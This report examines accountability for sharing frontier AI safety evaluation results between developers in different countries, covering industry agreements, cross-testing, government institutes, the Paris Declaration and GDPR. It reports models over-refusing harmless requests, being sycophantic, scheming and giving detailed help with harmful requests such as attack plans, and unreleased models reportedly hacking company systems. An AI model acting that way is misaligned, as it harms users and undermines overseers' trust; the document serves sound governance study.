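# Accountability for sharing frontier AI safety evaluation results between developers in different countries

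## What is shared, who shares it and what accountability means

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in California, Mistral AI in Paris and Alibaba in Hangzhou, build the most capable AI models. They run safety evaluations, which test whether a model behaves safely or what dangerous things it can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers publish summaries of the results but leave most of the underlying material unpublished. Some also share part of that material with other developers, either directly or through an industry forum, a government institute or an outside evaluator.

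Accountability requires that someone can check whether the results are true, whether the sender had the right to share them, and whether the recipient keeps them safe and uses them properly. Regulators and courts might manage this together within one country, but no single authority can do it all when the sender and recipient work under different legal systems.

Governments say they want more of this exchange, but few have built arrangements for it. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, with seven companies taking part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, but the presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that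 the French safety group CeSIA judged that the text lacks teeth. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that only seven had relatively stable arrangements for notifying other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and running joint exercises.

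### What a safety evaluation produces

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes the main evaluation methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with standard scoring, so that others can repeat the test and compare models. In red-teaming, testers attack the model much as a criminal would and record which attacks succeed. In a controlled trial, researchers might give one group of people the model and another only a web search, then compare how well the groups carry out the same steps of a laboratory protocol. The difference between the groups is the "uplift" that the model provides.

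Results also depend on whether the model's safeguards were active. A maximal capability evaluation takes place before the developer adds safeguards, and testers use every aid that fits the threat to find the upper limit of what the model can do. A safeguard evaluation takes place afterwards and tests how well the safeguards work. A low score on questions about pathogens may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that it refused to answer. If it refused, the danger returns as soon as someone finds a way around the refusals.

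Evaluation data means everything that a safety evaluation produces or uses, from a single percentage to the evaluators' private notes. Some of it is hazardous information, meaning content that could help someone cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the most direct guide to who should receive what. The first of its three tiers is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The third is for those who must guard against the risk, usually the model's own developer and sometimes a government agency. The Forum wrote the tiers only for biology tests and did not give transcripts their own tier, so the table below extends the scheme slightly.

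| Kind of evaluation data | What it contains | Widest suitable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | The share of attempts that succeeded, or an overall risk level | The public, unless the score itself confirms a specific new threat |
| Method and test harness | The design of the test, the model version, and the software, tools, prompts and limits with which the evaluators ran the model | The public for an outline; trusted networks for the detail |
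| Test items | The questions or tasks | The public for harmless examples; a few parties with a need for private sets |
| Transcripts | The full record of each attempt: what the tester or the software entered and what the model answered | Varies with the content of each transcript |
| Hazardous findings | Steps towards a weapon, or a working method of defeating a particular model's safeguards | Those who can fix or contain the problem |

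These are defaults. The Frontier Model Forum would let information about a vulnerability circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. It also accepts that developers may sometimes share private test sets with each other through a trusted network. The right tier can also depend on the result. Some of the experts it consulted want fuller disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to examine that claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level. So someone who receives a report with few details has trouble telling whether the sender left out the rest because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

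A headline score is the easiest thing to send, but it is close to useless on its own. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They ask developers to state how many items the test had and how graders marked them, which exact version of the model took it, which safeguards were active, and what the testers did to draw out the model's full ability. They also ask for the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and a human score for comparison. In one of their examples, OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open ones to make the test harder. The o3 score is therefore not directly comparable with scores from the original version.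 The World Internet Conference also notes that one model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and red-team tasks.

Developers have reasons for secrecy besides danger to the public. A detailed description of a test harness may reveal how a developer gets the best performance out of its model, and a forecast of a model's abilities shows rivals something of its developer's plans. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories described arguments and redactions where trade secrets overlapped with information about risk, though the article gives no figures on how often such problems occur. Transcripts may also identify the people who took part.

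*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating commercially sensitive information from information about dangers. Developers would tell only governments how they build and deploy their models, but would share safety evaluation results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, and a test of a capability in one will often reveal something about a capability in the other. In biology, for example, a model's skill at designing genetic sequences would be reported only to governments, while evidence that it could help to alter a dangerous agent would also go to rival developers.

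### Why a developer would tell a rival, and why it might not

The best reason to share evaluation results is that models from different companies share weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read. Either can spread rapidly from one system to another, as the World Internet Conference notes, and no single company sees the whole path. A developer that reports such an attack gives its rivals a chance to fix the weakness before someone uses the attack on their customers.

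Sharing can also give early warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near-misses and other worrying signals often fall below the legal threshold for reporting, and that voluntary exchange suits them better. Similarly, if one company's model begins to give competent help with a dangerous laboratory task, other companies have reason to expect something similar from their own next models. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer might tighten its safety rules after learning this.

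The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer judges a new model by comparing it with models that evaluators have already examined. A new model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one probably adds less risk. When the models come from different companies, this inference works only if both companies ran the same test in the same way, so they need to exchange methods as well as scores.

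But developers have solid commercial reasons not to share evaluation results. Kolt and colleagues list the loss of intellectual property, damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits and the fear that competitors will not take the same risks. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a voluntary forum triggers a duty to report to a regulator. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that private exchange between competitors may also attract the attention of competition authorities, but he expects no such concern when a company informs the public or a government.

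Kolt and colleagues address concerns about free-riding with a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. The rule gives developers a reason to contribute, but a much weaker reason to make their contributions complete or even true, since a developer could submit flattering scores and still receive everyone else's warnings. Someone therefore has to be able to question developers about what they submit.

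### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the government of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

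This definition is deliberately narrow. A company that publishes a safety report has been transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because no particular forum has to examine the report. The obligation need not come from a statute, since Bovens also counts voluntary audits, in which the actor imposes the duty on itself. Accountability differs from merely supplying information because it requires the possibility of consequences, though no one has to actually suffer a penalty. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get wrongs put right.

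Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the definition fits companies well enough. In an exchange of evaluation data, both sides are actors. The sender must answer for whether the results are true and whether it was lawful to send them, and the recipient for how it stores and uses them and whether it responds to warnings. The recipient can also serve as a forum of sorts, because it can question the sender and stop sharing its own results if the answers are poor. But it is a competitor, it cannot see inside the sender's laboratory, and the only real penalty it can impose is to leave the exchange, which would also mean losing the warnings.

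Bovens identified two problems in government that get worse across borders. The first is the problem of many eyes, in which an actor answers to several forums that have their own standards and may judge the same conduct differently. The second is the problem of many hands. Contractors, evaluators, security staff and executives may all have contributed to one misleading result, so an outsider will struggle to work out who should answer for it.

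Outside forums take several forms, and their names are easy to confuse. An audit is an independent check of claims or conduct against a stated standard. It normally begins when the developer commissions it or a law requires it, and its terms set in advance what the auditor may see, which can be a great deal. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give outside assessors saved versions of its models, source code, training and evaluation data, and access to its monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. An auditor can report that a claim is false, but cannot ordinarily order the company to act on that finding. The auditor may not control publication either. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators need the company's consent to publish confidential information.

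An oversight body monitors an activity continuously and can open an inquiry without a commission or a complaint. Its founding law or agreement determines which records it may demand and whether it can order changes. An ombudsman usually starts from a complaint, investigates that case using the files its mandate lets it see, and recommends or occasionally orders a remedy. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. They rely on a parliament to pressure a minister, who then pressures the agency. No parliament has authority over both a Californian company and a Chinese one, so an ombudsman for both would need another source of leverage.

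### Four ways the exchange can fail

The sender may supply false or selective results, as companies in other industries have done. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Selective reporting is harder to catch than fabrication because every number in the report can be accurate. A developer might report only the tests it ran with safeguards active, or test several versions of a model and report only the most reassuring result.

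The data may leak, or the recipient may misuse it. Kolt and colleagues worry about both criminals who intercept a report and the intended recipient. A rival could use a description of a dangerous ability to build that ability, or use a test harness for commercial advantage. The danger increases with onward transfer, when the recipient passes the data to someone else, because the sender may have no agreement with the new holder and may not even know that the new holder exists.

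An accurate and secure transfer can still be unlawful. The sender may lack the right to send personal data abroad, may owe someone else a duty of confidence, or may need a government licence. Unlawful transfer becomes far more likely once data crosses a border. Kolt and colleagues do not include it among the obstacles to their scheme, though they list counterparts to the other three failures.

Finally, a developer may receive a true and lawful warning and fail to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum says that having a mechanism for receiving reports does not mean having the capacity to respond to them. The warning may reach a team without the authority to delay a release, or a company whose managers suspect that a competitor wants to slow them down. Governments are not obviously better prepared. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents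 and learning from them in only around 40 per cent of the countries it assessed.

Precautions against one failure can make another more likely. If the sender removes the transcripts to prevent a leak, the recipient loses the best evidence that the score was reported honestly. If lawyers take two months to clear a transfer, the warning may arrive after the release it concerns. McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial solution to the first problem. The developer shows the withheld details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's attestation, a signed statement, in its report. The recipient then has to trust the institute, which may be easier than trusting a rival, at least if the recipient's government trusts the institute's government.

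### An invented example

The following case is invented. Developer A, in California, tests a model's ability to help with biological weapons. It records 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, treats the attempts as independent, and keeps a transcript of each. Named contractors who live in Ireland wrote 200 of the transcripts. Fifty transcripts contain hazardous information. A wants to send the results to developer B in Paris and developer C in Hangzhou.

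## How evaluation results pass between developers today

Developer A could publish a summary of its results that B and C could both read. It would need a private channel to send anything more, and most existing channels connect American companies with each other or with governments that work closely with the United States. Public documents usually show who takes part in a channel and roughly what they share, but are much less clear about the terms and who would be held accountable for a breach.

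### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The most developed channel is the information-sharing agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Sharing is voluntary and limited to member firms, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what the firms could share and setting up legal protections. The Forum had also tested sharing on a small scale by alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports.

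The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and any of them can send or receive. All six are American or have an American parent. Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of the exchange may already cross a border, but neither Mistral AI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

Members can share information in three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The second is threats, which are attempts to break into or manipulate a frontier model, and may include details of suspected attackers. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously. Evaluation data falls mostly under the first and third. For example, a safeguard evaluation may reveal a new jailbreak, which belongs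 in the first category, while developer A's biological weapons test belongs in the third.

The Forum's public descriptions list what members may share but not what they must share, so a member that withheld an alarming score would not clearly have broken the agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum firmly separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. An incident report follows a specific event that has crossed a defined threshold, and it goes to a public authority, normally because a law or an order requires it. The Forum treats incident response, which means containing the damage, as a third activity. Its own agreement covers information sharing. This probably makes members more candid, but it also leaves no public authority in a position to ask a member what it did about a warning.

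The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, describes the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement. It reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance and evaluation datasets on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. But it did not give the number of exchanges, name a weakness that anyone had fixed or cite an outside review. The claims are plausible, but they come from the organization that runs the exchange, and outsiders cannot tell how often members use it.

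Outsiders also cannot read the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications (the original announcement, the February update and the May brief), but none of them contains the agreement's text or explains what happens to a member that breaks it. The Forum has published a list of permitted uses, all related to safety and security, and it mentions protections for intellectual property, so some terms probably bind the recipients. A member whose data was misused by another member might be able to rely on a contract. However, the Frontier Model Forum may not be a forum in Bovens's sense, because none of its published documents describes a power to question members or judge their conduct.

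An earlier promise to share information had a similar weakness. In 2023 the White House began collecting eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It created no mechanism to monitor them, so researchers had little evidence beyond what the companies disclosed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the 16 companies that signed, based on their disclosures up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. The Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. The scores measure only public disclosure, and a company may have shared a great deal privately without being free to say so.

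Members also use the Forum's channel for a purpose that has little to do with safety evaluations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were using it to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the American companies want to stop Chinese competitors from doing this in breach of their terms of service. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It would have trouble extending the channel to a company like developer C while its members use it to guard against such companies.

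### Developers testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct method. Each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's released models, so neither had to trust a rival's score, and then gave the other the results. On 27 August, Anthropic published *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI published its own account (OpenAI, 2025).

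Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used each other's public application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send requests to a model. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside its models, because the filters would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and the ChatGPT and Claude products may behave differently.

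Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained only to be helpful. Starting from 250 prompts, the auditor invented situations and played the user. Anthropic's misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 of 80 turns each. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, and it could not see which model it was judging unless that model identified itself. Researchers then reviewed some of the material by hand.

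Bowman and colleagues found no severe misalignment in any model, and o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most worrying on misuse. They often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks, usually in response to a simple request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4 per cent of the transcripts, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The transcripts came from deliberately extreme scenarios.

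OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and scheming, in which a model deceives the people it works for. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of guarding a password. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario they matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

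Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with Anthropic's testing software, and could not use any test that required the models' private reasoning. OpenAI's testers had developed some of their attacks against OpenAI's own models and reused them unchanged on Claude. The Claude models did well against these attacks, but nobody had searched for the ones that would work best on Claude.

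The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, so each could object to the other's findings. Outsiders could then judge the published results, whereas the Forum's agreement gives them nothing to judge. But the exercise could not have given early warning, because it covered only models that were already on sale. OpenAI had launched the newer GPT-5 before the reports came out. OpenAI replied that most of Anthropic's criticisms matched its existing priorities and that GPT-5 had improved in several of the areas. Anthropic could have checked the claimed improvements with a second round of tests. Neither company's description of the set-up includes terms for handling the data or penalties for misusing it.

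A binding contract might have filled that gap. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to one. According to a summary of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the companies and their lawyers had worked on the final details earlier in the year. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. Another summary, AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, adds that the deal excluded unreleased models.

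No public evidence shows that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the contract. SBS cites a source who was unsure whether they had finished negotiating before July, when unreleased OpenAI models hacked several companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but its source was a news programme's summary of other reporting. The outcome of the negotiations is therefore best treated as unknown.

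The ban on retaining data would have protected the tested company against leaks and made distillation harder. But a tester that had to delete its transcripts would have struggled to defend a disputed finding, and a later auditor would have had little to examine. Much would have depended on whether "data" included the tester's own notes and scores, which is unclear from the press reports.

Ehsan argues that voluntary cross-testing is unstable because the first company to join takes on a written record that the others avoid. A written warning from a rival is evidence that the developer knew about a danger. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, proposed in September 2026 that laboratories should review each other's models before release, and said that a company would face enormous liability if it ignored a rival's warning and released anyway. For anyone who wants to hold developers to account,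 this record is one of the best reasons for cross-testing. The 2025 exercise suggests that companies will sometimes accept such a record, at least for models they have already released.

Talks between the companies have since widened. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in contact about safety for several weeks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Later in September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that they promised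 to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary, and agreeing to meet does not commit the companies to exchanging evaluation results.

### Routes through government institutes and outside evaluators

Results can also reach other developers through a government institute. A developer gives the institute access to its model, the institute tests it, and other developers learn about the findings if the institute publishes them or passes them on.

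In the United States the institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that the three companies would give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. It can therefore see unreleased models from five competitors, who cannot see each other's. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal basis. The reported terms also do not include a promise to warn one company about a danger found in another's model.

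The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a similar role and also depends on the companies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the British institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, should tell other countries' institutes. Thurnherr warns that if either handles a company's secrets carelessly, developers may share only what the law requires. The threat of losing access makes the institutes careful with confidential data, but it may also make them reluctant to pass on a warning that the developer would prefer to keep private.

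Institutes in different countries meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At the first meeting, participants committed to sharing research findings and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each institute decide what to share.

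The network has made more progress on method. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree evaluators should explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, report each evaluation separately and state how uncertain the results are. It also lists open questions, including what information members should share. The United Kingdom is coordinating the network in 2026 and plans to turn the points of agreement into more detailed guidance.

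Thurnherr proposes a test to answer that open question. An institute with useful information would first ask whether any of it might be proprietary to a company, and then whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute would share the information with the network. If either is yes, it would withhold the information for now, though it might still share it with a single trusted ally. It would decide unclear cases individually. She applies the test to 14 kinds of information.

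| Default | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests after deployment; results of pre-deployment tests, once the model is on the market |
| Withhold from the network | Results of pre-deployment tests before the model is on the market; access to unreleased models; companies' cyber incident reports; model weights and other proprietary information |

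The same result can therefore move from one row to another on the day a company releases its model. Before release, a leak could give valuable information to a commercial competitor or a rival state. After release, that risk is lower, but the warning is also less valuable. Under Thurnherr's default, the network would work well for comparing methods but poorly for raising an alarm before release. She presents the scheme as provisional and accepts that it might change if governments gained stronger powers to demand information from companies.

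Her paper concerns exchanges between institutes, and a developer would still need its own government to pass the information on. If CAISI tested developer A's model and found a serious danger, it could tell the French institute through the network, and the French institute could tell developer B. Both steps would be optional, and a developer that received no warning would have no obvious right to complain. Developer C would have to wait for a public report or for direct contact between the American and Chinese governments.

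Third-party evaluators are another indirect route for results to pass between developers. Four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that Apollo will test selected models, some of them unreleased, for signs that they covertly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings. Other developers can learn from the evaluators' public reports but have no reported right to see the underlying evidence.

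### The Paris Declaration

None of the channels described so far includes a direct exchange between Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, and its American competitors. The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 brings some of these companies together, at least formally. It appears to be the text behind the Paris Call, although nine companies signed it and early reports of the Call counted seven. Government.nl, the Dutch government's website, carries the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

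The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom also signed, but the United States and China did not. Half of the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Google and Meta) have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

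The signatories' firmest promise on evaluation results is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them. This format could include the details that McCaslin and colleagues ask for. The signatories also agree to create a shared public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. But the declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or specify who decides which findings qualify.

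The wording on private exchange is weaker. Policymakers, researchers and developers commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and other signs of serious harm. They expect companies and governments to share this information among themselves and with each other. They have not yet agreed to build a cooperation mechanism, but they see value in exploring whether one would help.

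Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and in line with their existing arrangements. A company could reasonably read this as permission to carry on as before. The signatory governments promise secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns. These channels could matter more than the other promises, because an employee may know about a result that the company left out of its published findings.

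Like the French communiqué, the declaration contains no deadline or penalties. It does not specify who will run the repository, and it creates no body to receive complaints. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, so enforcement depends on each country's own law. If OpenAI failed to publish its findings, the French government could publicly point to the promise, but the declaration would give it no new power to compel an American company.

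### The channels compared

Some entries below are based on press reports, and the last column includes only what companies and governments have made public. Private contracts may contain stronger terms.

| Channel | Who sends to whom | What they send | Are the terms public? | Who answers for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies, to each other | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Summaries and permitted uses only | Presumably the member at fault, to the others; no published penalty |
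| Cross-tests of 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, to each other and then the public | Results of tests on released models | Design and findings, but no terms on data or breach | Unknown; each company could criticise the other in public |
| Proposed cross-testing contract | Anthropic and OpenAI, to each other | Results of tests on commercial models, with no retention of data | Press reports only | The company at fault, if the contract exists; no evidence that anyone signed it |
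| Testing by CAISI and UK AISI | Developers to an institute | Access to models, some of them unreleased | In outline | No published penalty; a developer can withdraw its cooperation |
| International Network | Institutes to each other | Mainly methods; results "as appropriate" | General aims only | Each institute, to its own government |
| OpenAI's third-party evaluators | OpenAI to four evaluators, which publish reports | Models, training data and monitoring records, as each evaluation requires | In outline | OpenAI and the evaluator, to each other under their contract |
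| Paris Declaration | Nine companies and nine governments, to the public and each other | Non-sensitive findings; warnings of serious harm | Yes, in full | National authorities may act under their own law; no joint body or penalty |

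## Personal data in evaluation records and its transfer abroad

Data protection law applies whichever channel the developers choose. Unlike those channels, it gives a public authority the power to stop a transfer and fine the sender. But the law is meant to protect the people whose details appear in the records, and it is much less help to a recipient that wants to know whether the results are true.

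### Where the personal data is

A score, such as developer A's 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, normally contains no personal data, but transcripts often contain some, including details about the testers. A red-teamer's transcript may include her name, account number and the times she worked, and her prompts show what she thought of trying. In a controlled trial, evaluators also record how well each participant carried out the laboratory steps. Automated testing, which Anthropic mostly used in the 2025 cross-tests, avoids collecting much of this data because people write few of the conversations.

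Other people can appear in the records too. Developers may reuse real customer conversations as test items, because invented ones may not resemble what people actually ask. Those conversations can mention illnesses, debts and relatives who never used the product. A model may also reproduce a real person's telephone number from its training data, which then stays in the transcript. A staff note that a contractor "gave up too early" is information about the contractor and also records the writer's opinion.

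### When a record is personal data, and for whom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about living people who are identified or identifiable. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) break the definition into two questions: whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. If either answer is no, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

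The hard case is pseudonymised data, in which the sender replaces names with codes and keeps the key linking the two. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether such data is still personal for a recipient without the key.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it took over the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the SRB could match the codes to the commenters. Some commenters complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who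 oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

The Court held that the comments related to their authors, because an opinion expresses its author's thinking. But it rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

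The SRB still had to name Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in its press release that an organisation's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, before any transfer, so whether Deloitte could later identify them was irrelevant. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The dispute arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets the principles that regulation shares with the GDPR in the same way.

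The ruling affects developer A even if its contractors' prompts are not opinions, because the prompts record what each contractor did, and the EDPB counts information about a person's actions as relating to that person. A should therefore tell the contractors, when it begins recording their work, that other developers may receive the transcripts. If A decides to share them later, removing the names will not make up for leaving this out of the privacy notice.

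Whether the transcripts are personal data for B depends on whether B could work out who wrote them. The EDPB requires the chance of this to be insignificant in practice, not zero. But B may have hired some of the same contractors, or employ someone who recognises their style of attack. A contract that forbids B to identify them would help, though the EDPB would not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore it. In some cases the assessment must also cover identification by hackers and foreign intelligence agencies. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the EDPB expects AI to make identification cheaper and quicker, so an assessment that is right today may later become wrong.

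If B is reasonably likely to pass the transcripts to another company that may be able to identify the contractors, the EDPB considers the data personal for that transfer, for the new recipient and, indirectly, for B.

Whether the data counts as personal also depends on the recipient's role. A third-party evaluator that works on A's instructions must treat the data as A would, even if it has no key. An independent recipient can assess the data from its own position. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) finds this reasoning hard to follow, since the same file would be anonymous for one company and fully regulated for another. The EDPB is concerned that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing their work.

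Even totals can reveal something about an individual. Suppose A reports 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, then withdraws one contractor's work and sends a corrected total of 291 in 980. B can subtract the second total from the first to see that the contractor succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, and if B knows whose work was withdrawn, it has her record. The EDPB tests for this by asking whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other information about her or draw a specific and meaningful inference about her from the data. A single overall score will normally allow none of these.

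### Whether EU reforms have changed the test

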